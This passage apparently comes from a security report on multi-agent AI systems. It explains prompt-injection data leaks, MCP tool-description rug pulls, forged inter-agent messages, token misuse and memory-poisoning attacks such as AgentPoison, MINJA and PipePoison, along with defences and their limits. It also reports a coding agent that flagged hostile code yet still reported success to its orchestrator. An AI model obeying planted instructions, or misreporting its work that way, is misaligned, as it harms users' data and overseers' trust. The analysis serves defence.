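Companies have since replaced these models, so the numbers are weak evidence about current products. They also average over strong and weak attacks, while a real attacker would reuse whatever worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, text disguised as a compliance policy caused one leak per 4 to 14 questions, compared with one per 19 to 150 for text that presented the theft as a step needed to unblock the request.

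According to Naik and colleagues, even a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, has access to the private table, and happens to retrieve the planted text. A leak would take longer at most companies, but the attacker has to plant the text only once.

In the team's mixed-model tests, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, which no longer looked hostile when it reached the orchestrator. With the roles swapped, the system leaked at most once in 84 questions, and not at all in four of six settings. A strong orchestrator model therefore gives limited protection if a weaker model reads the untrusted text.

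### Does adding agents make attacks easier?

Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. Neither setup could send email, so the attacker's goal was to copy the private data into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 questions alone and once every 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked alone, but leaked once every 78 to 500 questions under an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often under an orchestrator. The rates near one in 500 are based on about one leak each, so they are weak evidence. The effect of adding an agent seems to depend on the model, and testing an agent alone may not predict how the chain will behave.

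Few studies compare an attack on a group of agents with the same attack on a single agent. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only six of these evaluations included a single-agent test. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not whether the group made it easier.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites much-quoted success rates from earlier research of 41.2% for direct prompt injection, 52.9% for attacks through retrieved documents, and 82.4% for attacks that exploit one agent's trust in another. The order is plausible, since models may well be more likely to follow instructions from another agent than from an unknown source. However, the three figures match 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably the share of models that failed, not the share of attempts that worked. If so, the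 82.4% figure can't be used to estimate how many tries an attacker would need.

Attack success rates are hard to compare because studies count different things. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 evaluations and found that the 13 that calculated such a rate used different units and definitions of success. OMNI-LEAK counts a run as a success only if the correct numbers reach the attacker's address. A run in which they were emailed to another address counts as a failure, even though the company would still have lost the data.

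### Passing tokens along a chain

Agents prove their authority to other systems with access tokens, strings that a service accepts as evidence of permission. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In token relay, one agent passes the token it received to the next agent. This makes agents easy to connect because the second agent doesn't need its own account.

Suppose a member of company A's staff logs in to the console and asks the support agent to deal with a complaint. The console gives the agent a token with all of that person's access, and the agent passes it to the refund agent. The refund agent now has access to staff schedules and sales reports as well as the order. If the refund agent leaks the token, an attacker can use it from anywhere until it expires. The systems the refund agent contacts will also log only the staff member's name, so nobody can easily tell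 which agent acted.

In a safer design, a login service issues a new token for each hand-over. The token should identify both the staff member and the agent acting for them, work for only one service, cover one order, and expire within minutes. The program around the model should attach the token to the request and keep it out of the context window, where an injection could make the model repeat it.

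Yang and colleagues describe Agentic JWT, one proposed way to carry more information along the chain. It ties a token to the user's request and the current workflow. They consider it an open problem to preserve such limits when agents rephrase a task, and to revoke authority once copies of a credential have spread.

### Permissions that change between check and use

A permission can be valid when a program checks it but no longer valid when an agent uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Agent chains tend to widen the gap because a task may wait for a person's approval or another agent's reply.

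Suppose a manager at company A approves a £400 refund in the morning and the refund agent pays it that afternoon. In between, the shopper may have received the money from their bank, an attacker may have changed the account details, or the manager may have left the company. The payment tool should therefore recheck everything just before it pays. The approval should also apply only to one exact order, amount and account, so that a change to any of them cancels it.

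Researchers have hardly measured these gaps in agent systems. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the set of agents stayed fixed throughout the test, and the other two allowed only limited additions. Such tests provide little evidence of how quickly a running chain detects that someone has removed an agent or revoked its access.

### Tool descriptions altered after approval

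The same gap affects tools. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the host application places in the model's context. The user approves the tool once, but the server's owner can change the description later, which security researchers call a rug pull.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack in April 2025, a few months after MCP appeared. An agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that the attackers controlled. The second server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user had approved the tool and the server had started a second time, the server changed the tool's description to instruct the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to another number and include the user's chat history.

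The attack worked without the agent calling the hostile tool, because the model read that tool's description along with all the others. Isolating the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the harm came through the trusted WhatsApp server. The user had to confirm each message, but the confirmation box seemed to show only a short greeting because the stolen text was past its right edge.

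The programmer Simon Willison argued that host applications can prevent rug pulls by showing users each tool's description and warning them if it changes. Pinning automates this by having the host store a fingerprint of the description the user approved and refuse to load a different one until someone reviews it. Gaire and colleagues also recommend signed tool definitions, which prove who published a tool. A signature stops outsiders from tampering but would not have stopped this attack, because the hostile server's owner could have signed the new description.

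Pinning does not stop attacks that arrive through tool results. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read it and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder to get working, perhaps because the model had been trained to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

### Forged messages between agents

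*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an "agent-in-the-middle" attack, in which an attacker with access to the connection between agents reads their messages and inserts instructions, without having to compromise any agent. Attackers can also forge the fields that identify a message's sender, and other agents and monitoring screens may accept those fields without checking them.

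The company label is the most dangerous field to forge in the retailers' service. The payment tool uses it to choose an account, so a message with the wrong label could pay company A's shopper with company B's money. Signing each message would stop an outsider from changing the label, but the support agent could still fill it in wrongly. The payment tool would be safer if it took the company from the session's token, which no model can edit.

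### Mistakes that later agents accept as fact

False information can spread through a chain without any attacker. Suppose the support agent writes "photo confirms breakage" about an email with no attachment. The refund agent can't see the email, so it accepts the statement and issues the refund. To a reviewer, the refund agent's approval then looks like independent confirmation, though it relies on the same mistake. If a false statement enters at 2% of hand-overs and nobody checks, nearly 10% of chains with five hand-overs will contain at least one.

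An attack and a mistake may look identical by the time they reach the last agent, but they need different responses. An attacker chooses the goal and will change the wording when a filter blocks it. Hostile text also often has to address the agent or request something odd, which a detector can look for. A mistake has no such features and reads like any other sentence in the case file, but a simple comparison with the original record will often catch it because nobody is adapting it to get past the checks.

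An attacker's code and an agent's misleading report can also combine to carry an attack forward. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attacks that tried to give an outsider remote control of a computer. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the hostile code and added warnings to it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run the code.

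Having more agents vote on a decision provides only limited protection. Classical fault-tolerance methods guarantee a correct group decision only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so three bad agents out of seven are too many. Agents that share a model or a source may also all make the same mistake. The review by Yang and colleagues includes a study in which every report was true but the selection of reports led the group to a false conclusion. For a refund decision, checking the original email provides better evidence than having five agents agree on a summary of it.

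### What the defences stop, and what they cost

The table compares six defences against the problems above.

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Agents using each other's permissions; logs that don't show which agent acted | Misuse of an agent's own permissions | More accounts to set up, review and close |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Access outside the task; use of a stolen token after it expires | Harm within the task, such as a false refund on the right order | Someone must define each task's limits; long jobs need renewals |
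| Authenticated messages | Outsiders posing as agents or altering messages | Hostile text that a genuine agent passes on | Key management; all agents must support the same scheme |
| Pinned tool definitions | Descriptions that change after approval | Tools that were hostile from the start; hostile tool results | A new review for every update |
| Limits on data flow | Private data leaving by a route the program controls | Routes nobody thought of; paraphrased data that has lost its label | Some legitimate messages fail |
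| Approval of consequential actions | Actions that a careful reviewer would question | Actions below the threshold; misleading confirmation screens | Staff time and delay; reviewers who get used to clicking yes |

In OMNI-LEAK, limiting where data could go would probably have helped most. If the email tool could send only to addresses inside the company, no text in the database could have made it send the numbers to the attacker's outside account. The company would need another rule to stop agents from copying private records into the public table. Naik and colleagues instead recommend monitors before and after every exchange between agents, though they did not test any. Monitors may help, but one that reads only the messages between agents could miss an instruction that an agent has already paraphrased.

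AppOmni recommends human approval for any ServiceNow tool that changes records or sends email, and reports that its attacks worked only when tools ran without that approval. It also advises putting agents into small teams, each with the tools for one job. An injection can still succeed, but it can use only that team's tools. Companies should also check a setting, off by default, that removes supervision from all of an agent's tools if any one of them is autonomous.

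Approval works only if the reviewer sees what will happen. The WhatsApp user got a confirmation box and could easily have approved the theft. A program, not the model, should build the confirmation screen and show the full message and the recipient's name. Approval limits also need a running total, or an attacker could collect twenty small refunds, each below company A's threshold.

The simple defence of making agents ignore all outside instructions would break some ordinary work. *ATrust* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a test set with 60 tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions it finds while working, and 560 cases of injected instructions. Results for a defence should therefore include both how many tasks the agent still completes and how many attacks succeed.

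Defences have been tested less than attacks. Of the 44 evaluations in the review by Yang and colleagues, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence. The review found even less evidence on recovery. Removing a hostile ticket does not undo its effects, because agents may already have copied its contents into notes, files or memory, or handed out credentials in response to it. Someone has to find each copy and revoke each credential, which is only possible if the logs record where they went.

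### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Many of these defences need a point where a program can inspect an action before it happens. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), launched on 27 May 2026, specifies such points in a form that different products can share. Its creators have since donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation in September. The similarly named Microsoft Agent Control Specification is a separate project.

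ACS uses hooks, which make the program that runs an agent pause at set moments and send details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. The Guardian can allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer the decision. For example, when the refund agent tries to pay, a hook could send the order, the amount and the account to the Guardian, which could apply the intersection rule and deny a payment on someone else's order. ACS defines the messages between the two programs, but the company has to write the rules itself.

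The draft documentation for version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks. A product must support the hooks for the start and end of a session, the incoming request, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. It must also keep a log in which each entry is mathematically linked to the previous one, so that later changes can be detected, and it must reject repeated copies of an old request.

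Everything else is recommended or comes in optional profiles. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, a founding contributor, explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026) that this lets a small product adopt only the core. The layered approach will probably help adoption, but the core leaves out some of what an agent chain needs most. The hooks for starting another agent and for writing to memory are only recommended, and records of where each piece of data came from belong to an optional profile. Without those records, a Guardian may see the refund agent's request but be unable to tell that the reason for it came from a stranger's email.

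Another optional profile covers an inventory of the agent's models, tools, MCP servers and memory stores, and an extension reports changes during a session. Those reports would reveal a new tool or a new version of an old one. They might miss the rug pull that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a hostile server could rewrite a tool's description without changing any of the listed fields (identifier, name, version, provider and capability).

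The standard is also unfinished. When it launched, contributors were still working out how companies should authenticate agents and give them short-lived credentials. A roadmap in a copy of the project's code lists support for denying and modifying actions within MCP and Agent2Agent under a later version. The hooks also need protection because they can inspect and change an agent's actions. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) deals with attackers who take control of hook updates and use them to steer an agent.

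## Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. Suppose a shopper writes to company A about a late parcel and falsely claims that the company refunds orders under £50 without a photo. When the session closes, the support agent saves the claim as a note on company A's refund policy. A week later, another shopper reports a broken mug. The agent finds the note and requests the refund without asking for a photo.

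The person who planted the claim took no part in the second session, and nothing in the second shopper's email was suspicious. OWASP classifies this as ASI06 in its agentic list.

### How it differs from related problems

A prompt injection in one session loses its effect once the attacker's text leaves the context window, unless it also poisons the agent's memory, for example with an instruction to remember something. The email about the parcel contained a false statement but no instruction, so a team that looks only for injected instructions may miss it.

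Memory poisoning changes only stored text that the program later adds to the model's context, so an operator who finds the bad text can delete it. Training-data poisoning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer may have to retrain the model to undo it.

An agent can also save a false note accidentally, perhaps by mistaking a one-off goodwill refund for a policy. The note might be identical to an attacker's, and the agent would act on it in the same way. But an attacker chooses a claim that benefits them, and can word it so that the agent is likely to save, retrieve and follow it.

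### Writing, retrieval and use

A poisoned memory does harm only if it gets through three stages.

1. **Writing.** The agent, or a separate program that manages its memory, stores content that keeps the attacker's meaning. This fails if the agent ignores the claim or leaves it out of its summary.
2. **Retrieval.** A later session brings the entry into the context. Most systems return only the few entries closest in meaning to the new request, so the false note competes with genuine notes about refunds. Some assistants load every memory into every session, in which case retrieval cannot fail.
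3. **Use.** The model acts on the entry. It may instead disregard the note or follow better evidence, such as the return policy in company A's document index.

Researchers use "success rate" for any of these stages, so a rate means little until the reader knows which stage it measures.

### The odds over several sessions

Some invented numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose the agent writes the false note with probability 0.9. Once the note is in memory, the agent retrieves and uses it with probability 0.3 in each relevant session. The chance of harm in one session is

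0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or 27%.

Over five independent sessions, the chance that the agent follows the note at least once is

0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.75, or 75%.

The 0.9 appears only once because the agent writes the note only once. Treating each session as an independent 27% chance would give 79%, which is too high. The total cannot exceed 90%, however many sessions follow.

The sessions are often not independent, because they all draw on the same note. Suppose the agent finds and follows half of all stored notes in 60% of sessions, because of how they are worded, and never follows the other half. The average is still 30%, so the chance of harm in one session is still 27%. But the chance of harm in at least one of five sessions is 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 45%, which is lower than if the sessions were independent.

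The odds can also change over time. Newer notes may crowd the false one out of the search results. But if the agent pays a refund without a photo and records that it did so, the second note supports the first and makes another such refund more likely.

### Early attacks and their assumptions

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could add entries directly to an agent's memory or document store. Each entry paired a request containing a trigger, a short string of words, with an example of a harmful action. They searched by program for a trigger that would place all requests containing it close together in the vector space used for retrieval, and far from ordinary requests. Requests with the trigger then retrieved the attacker's entries, while other requests worked as usual.

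The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure matches the retrieval rate of about 81%. The attack achieved its final goal, such as a collision, in about 63% of tests. The victim's requests in these tests already contained the trigger, which a real attacker would first have to insert.

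*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries, but the attack requires that the agent keep one memory for all its users.

Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the process with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent keeps making the same switch because it now retrieves its earlier memory entries as examples. The memory ends up holding normal-looking questions about A, each paired with reasoning that fetches B's data.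 When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves these entries and copies their reasoning.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the wrong result the attacker intended. But the agents' memories were nearly empty. The medical agent started with four records and the others with none, and ordinary users added only 30 to 50 queries. Chen and colleagues had earlier expanded the same medical agent's memory to 700 records, because almost every attack they tried succeeded when it held only four. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset but stayed near 98% in a simulated web shop.

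### What survives a summary

The AgentPoison and MINJA attacks both rely on the memory storing text nearly unchanged. In many newer memory systems, a model extracts facts from a conversation, rewrites them and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested both attacks on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, with 2,000 ordinary entries in each agent's memory.

| Attack | Success when the system stored text unchanged | Success when the system extracted and rewrote facts |
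|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 0–31% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 1–26% |

AgentPoison was less effective when the memory system rewrote what it stored, because the attack depends on exact words. The system often dropped the trigger as noise, reworded it, or stored it separately from the harmful content. Rewriting also removed parts of MINJA's chain of reasoning.

A false claim is much harder to remove, because it doesn't depend on exact words. A model that summarises a conversation keeps what looks useful for later, such as a refund rule, and summarising doesn't require checking whether the rule is true. The summary may even make the claim more convincing by leaving out the shopper's uncertainty and the fact that a shopper said it. For example, "I think you don't need a photo under £50" could become "No photo needed under £50".

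Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, also called MemPoison, to get a trigger through this process. They made the trigger resemble a name, since models usually copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. They also tied the trigger to the false content in a single sentence, so that the memory system would store both as one fact. The attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests across the three systems, but it never succeeded on Mem0 without that link.

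The attacker either talks to an agent with shared memory or plants text in a document the agent will read. Every test request contained the trigger, so the success rate doesn't account for how often a real user's request would contain it. The attacker could hide the trigger in a second document that the user asks the agent to read, but this adds another step that can fail.

### How readily agents store false content

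Dash and colleagues tested attacks by people who cannot talk to the agent but can put text in the web pages, emails and files it reads. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they searched the agent's memory for the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. They then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the planted content.

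In the table, "written" is the share of attempts that reached memory, and "used" is the share of written entries that affected the later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written, used | HERMES: written, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A direct request to remember something | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
| Conditional command insertion | A request that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
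| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | The same claim many times, so that a summary treats it as important | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact of the kind the agent's instructions tell it to save | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| False precedent insertion | A fake record of a task that went well | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task with a hostile step, which the agent turns into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58%, 62% |

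The benchmark's headline success rate of 50.46%, an average for the two agents, counts only whether an attack wrote an entry to memory. On average, 41.05% of the written entries then affected the later session. Multiplying the two rates class by class shows that about 5% of attempts succeeded at both stages on OpenClaw, compared with about 43% on HERMES.

The gap comes mostly from how the two agents handle memory, since they ran on the same model. HERMES saves information more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. These features help HERMES with long projects but also make it easier to poison.

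These rates may not carry over to other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the team also placed the hostile text beside the user's request and labeled it untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

Newer models can save false content just as readily. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document that the user shares makes an assistant store a false memory about that user. One model proposed wordings for the attack and a second explained why unsuccessful ones had failed, until this process produced a template that worked for many documents and many false memories. The team tested the template on 700 combinations of document and false memory.

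GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of tests, the highest rate of any model, when it managed its own memory and the false content concerned preferences or beliefs. When a separate program managed the memory, the rate was 75.0%. It fell to 46.5% when the false memory was also meant to change the agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 64.2% down to 5.5% across the same settings.

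The attack's wording affected its success even more than the setting did. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review, worked in only 4.2% of tests on GPT-5.5, compared with 99.8% for the tuned template in the same tests.

The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. It chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the results show that real products were vulnerable but not how often a new attack would succeed.

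### Detectors built for prompt injection

Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection defences on MPBench and found that they cover only part of the memory-poisoning problem, so a company's existing injection filter may miss some of these attacks.

PromptArmor, which uses a large model to inspect text, did best, flagging 68% of the attacks and only 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with a visible pattern, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or tasks. PIGuard, a smaller detector, caught 52% of the first kind and 18% of the second. The other two, CommandSans and DataFilter, flagged about half of all harmless inputs, which would make them hard to use.

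The team then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. PromptArmor got slightly worse overall. PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks rose from 18% to 47%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, though PIGuard's improvement suggests that better training examples can close some of the gap.

The conclusion is probably right for false facts. "Refunds under £50 need no photo" reads the same whether it is true or false. To recognise it as an attack, a detector would need either company A's real policy or a record showing that the sentence came from a shopper. The next section covers defences that use this information, and their drawbacks.

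### From stored note to harmful action

A stored memory mostly affects requests on its own subject. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories among genuine ones and then started new sessions, half of them on a related topic. The table gives the ranges across six models.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the false memory | 90–98% | 3–18% |
| The model acted on it, once it was in the context | 42–89% | 0–17% |
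| All three stages succeeded, for preferences and beliefs | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| All three stages succeeded, for agent actions | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The lowest rate for agent actions, 3%, is probably that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored poisoned memories. But when a poisoned memory was in its context, the model followed it in 60% of related sessions. A model that rarely saves false content may still act on false content already in its memory.

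These results are fairly reassuring for a general assistant, because most requests will be unrelated to any one false memory. A specialised agent is more exposed. Company A's support agent handles many refund requests, so a false note about refunds is relevant to a large share of its sessions.

The sleeper tests looked at one later session at a time, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through long series of tasks. The benchmark has 155 series, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack, and supports five memory systems. The attacker's only action is to add text to a single tool result. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on series that stay within one of the four areas. The team tuned the hostile text to each memory system.

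| Memory system | Series in which the system stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent served the attacker | Series with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Hostile text was easy to store almost everywhere, but its later effect varied about fivefold. Graphiti stored it every time and was still the safest of the five. Its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking series that the team inspected, those facts left out untuned hostile text that Graphiti had stored word for word.

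MemoryDojo also shows that attack successes within a series are not always independent. With untuned text, agents using Letta served the attacker in 15% of later tasks, but did so at least once in only 17% of series. If tasks had been independent, even the shortest series, with two later tasks, would have had a 28% chance of at least one success. The harm was concentrated in a few series, where the agent followed the false memory repeatedly.

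The hostile text also spread within memory. Agents that acted on it often recorded what they had done, which created new poisoned entries. In the tuned attacks, between 37% and 63% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these newer entries, so deleting the original entry would not have removed all the hostile text.

The attack is weaker when memory is already full. When agents started with about 48 old conversations in memory and then ran tasks from all four areas, they served the attacker in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But the risk accumulates over a long series of tasks. With Memora, the agent still served the attacker at least once in 45% of these series.

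### An attack tuned to all three stages

Changes that help an attack at one stage can hurt it at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this on four earlier attacks. Adding words to make the text easier to retrieve cut the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems then rewrote the text, which cut the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

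In PipePoison, an attack published in September 2026, the attacker runs copies of common agent software and tests a text on them. The attacker finds the stage where the attack fails most often and has a model revise the text to fix that failure. The attacker then publishes the revised text where an agent may read it, without ever contacting the victim's system.

The team tested 300 tasks on 12 combinations of agent and memory software. Each victim's memory held 1,000 ordinary entries, including the correct answers. When the attacker's copy matched the victim's set-up, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 73.4% of tests. Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of tests. When both the victim's software and its models differed from all the attacker's copies, the attack still succeeded in 58% to 64% of tests, so an attacker doesn't need to know which product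 a company uses. Eight defences reduced the success rate to between 41% and 66%.

In the main tests, a tool returned three results, one of which was the hostile page. When the tool returned ten results, the attack's success rate fell to about 50% because the agent was less likely to save the hostile page. An agent that reads many sources at once may therefore be somewhat safer than the main tests suggest.

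The matched tests also show that multiplying average rates gives only an estimate. The attack succeeded in 73.4% of tests, although the write rate (76.1%) multiplied by the retrieval rate (94.2%) gives 71.7%, which should be the upper limit. This is probably because texts that survived writing were also easier to retrieve, or because the automated judge of the write stage missed some successes.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

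The figures for sleeper poisoning (99.8%), PipePoison (73.4%) and the attacks in MPBench (50.46%) cannot be used to compare how dangerous the attacks are, because the studies gave attackers different access and counted different things.

| Study | How the attacker reaches memory | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Writes to the store directly | Requests with the trigger that ended in the attacker's goal | 63% |
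| MINJA | Sends queries to an agent with shared memory | Later queries about the victim that went wrong as intended | 77% |
| MPBench | Plants text in content the agent reads | Attempts that the agent wrote to memory | 50% |
| Sleeper poisoning | Plants text in a document the user shares | Attempts that the agent wrote to memory, for the most vulnerable model and setting | 99.8% |
| MemPoison | Talks to the agent or plants text | Requests with the trigger that produced the attacker's answer | Up to 95% |
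| PipePoison | Publishes text that a tool returns | Attempts that got through all three stages | 73% |
| MemoryDojo | Adds text to one tool result | Later tasks in which the agent served the attacker | 9–46% |

The studies also used different models and different amounts of genuine content in memory, from none at the start of some MINJA tests to 23,000 entries for AgentPoison's driving agent.

Reported success rates vary widely even for the same attack. Dong and colleagues reported 77% for MINJA, while Zang and colleagues measured an average of 48%, and Wang and colleagues measured between 1% and 26% on systems that rewrite memories. Both later teams tested the attack on Mem0, where Zang's team measured 40% to 53% and Wang's team 3% to 14%. The two teams had adapted the attack differently and filled the memory with different amounts of genuine content.

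Comparisons within one study are more useful, because every attack faces the same systems. Zang and colleagues, for example, measured 36% for sleeper poisoning in the tests where PipePoison reached 73%. But researchers know their own attack best and have a reason to tune it more carefully than the others, so the true gap may be smaller. To measure its risk, a company has to test its own agent with a realistic amount of genuine memory and count how often a planted note changes the agent's behavior.

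### Attempts on real assistants

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants seen in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

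The prompts were attached to buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contained a request to summarize the page and another to remember the company as, for example, an authority on health or finance. Because the text arrives as the user's message, the assistant has more reason to obey it than if it had found the same words on a web page.

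All the senders were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Many probably saw the prompts as marketing, since a free software package that generates such buttons promotes them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Very little is known about the effect of these attempts. Microsoft demonstrated on a made-up website that such a link could add an entry to an assistant's memory. It said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. It did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any later gave a different recommendation.

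Microsoft may have undercounted the attempts, because it counted only links that appeared in email. The searches it recommends to security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", so they would also miss a prompt that just states a false fact. An assistant's supplier could measure the effect by counting how many users have a stored memory that recommends one of the 31 companies, then comparing the assistant's answers with and without that memory.

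## Protecting an agent's memory

Company A's support agent has saved a false rule from a shopper's email that orders under £50 need no photo. The company and its supplier could have stopped the agent from saving the rule. They can still catch it in storage, when a later session retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. If the agent has already acted on it, they can limit the damage once someone discovers the rule. The table lists each kind of defence with the assumption it relies on and an attack that gets past it.

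| Moment | Defence | Assumption | Attack it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a write | Reject, limit or label content from outsiders | The program can identify the true source of each piece of text | A false rule sent from a hijacked staff account |
| In storage | Hashes and signatures that reveal changes | The entry was genuine when the program recorded its hash | A false entry that the agent itself saved |
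| At retrieval | A screen that drops suspicious entries | False entries look different from genuine ones or contradict them | A plausible rule on a subject that no other note covers |
| Before use | A check on the source of the values behind an action | Every harmful action passes through the check | A false answer that leads a person to act |
| After discovery | Tracing, rollback and deletion | Someone notices, and the logs link each memory to its effects | A leak of data that the attacker has already copied |

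### Recording where a memory came from

Many of these defences need provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has changed it since. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its source, time of writing, later changes and uses, any conflict with newer evidence, and any event that made it invalid. The program around the model should fill in the source, based on the channel through which the text arrived. If the model inferred the source from the text alone, an attacker could pass off an email as coming from company A's head office.

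A summary should inherit the lowest trust level of its sources:

trust(summary) = min(trust(source 1), …, trust(source n)).

Suppose the agent summarises nine pages of company A's return policy together with one shopper's email. Averaging the trust of the sources would rate the summary 90% trustworthy, but its only sentence about photos may have come from the email. Rewriting the email's claim doesn't verify it, so the claim deserves no more trust than before.

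*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses "laundering" for tricks that make untrusted text look trusted. One trick is to have the text summarised. Another is to get a trusted tool to repeat it, for example when company A's order system returns a comment that the shopper typed. The tool's output should therefore inherit the lowest trust level of its inputs. Ten emails that make the same claim also remain untrusted, since one person may have sent them all.

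The drawback of inheritance is that distrust spreads. After a few months, most of an agent's notes may descend from some outside email. Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to limit this in *MemLineage* by estimating, from 0 to 1, how much each source influenced a new note. The note inherits distrust only from sources whose estimated influence is above a threshold.

Ignoring sources whose influence falls below a threshold reduces unnecessary warnings, but it can also remove the warning from an attacker's text after enough rewrites. In one of the team's test schedules, influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. The fifth link in the chain scores 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove the warning. If no source passes the threshold, the system treats the note as trusted by default, though a company can reverse that setting.

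### A refund rule from a shopper's email

The support agent should store the shopper's statement as a claim about one case. The program fills in every field below except the text.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | The shopper says that orders under £50 need no photo |
| Source | Shopper's email, with its ticket number |
| Writer | Support agent, by summarising |
| Trust level | Outside sender |
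| Scope | Company A, this shopper's case only |
| Permitted use | Replying to this shopper |
| Barred use | Deciding or justifying a refund |
| Expiry | When the case closes |

The note's scope keeps it out of other shoppers' cases, so the note could not have affected the later refund for the broken mug. The limit on how the note can be used protects company A in the dishonest shopper's own case.

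The agent should look up the return policy itself in the document index every time. If company A really has dropped the photo requirement, its staff can change the policy there. The drawback is that the agent can't learn anything general from shoppers, such as a packaging fault that many of them report, until someone at the company confirms it.

### Before a write

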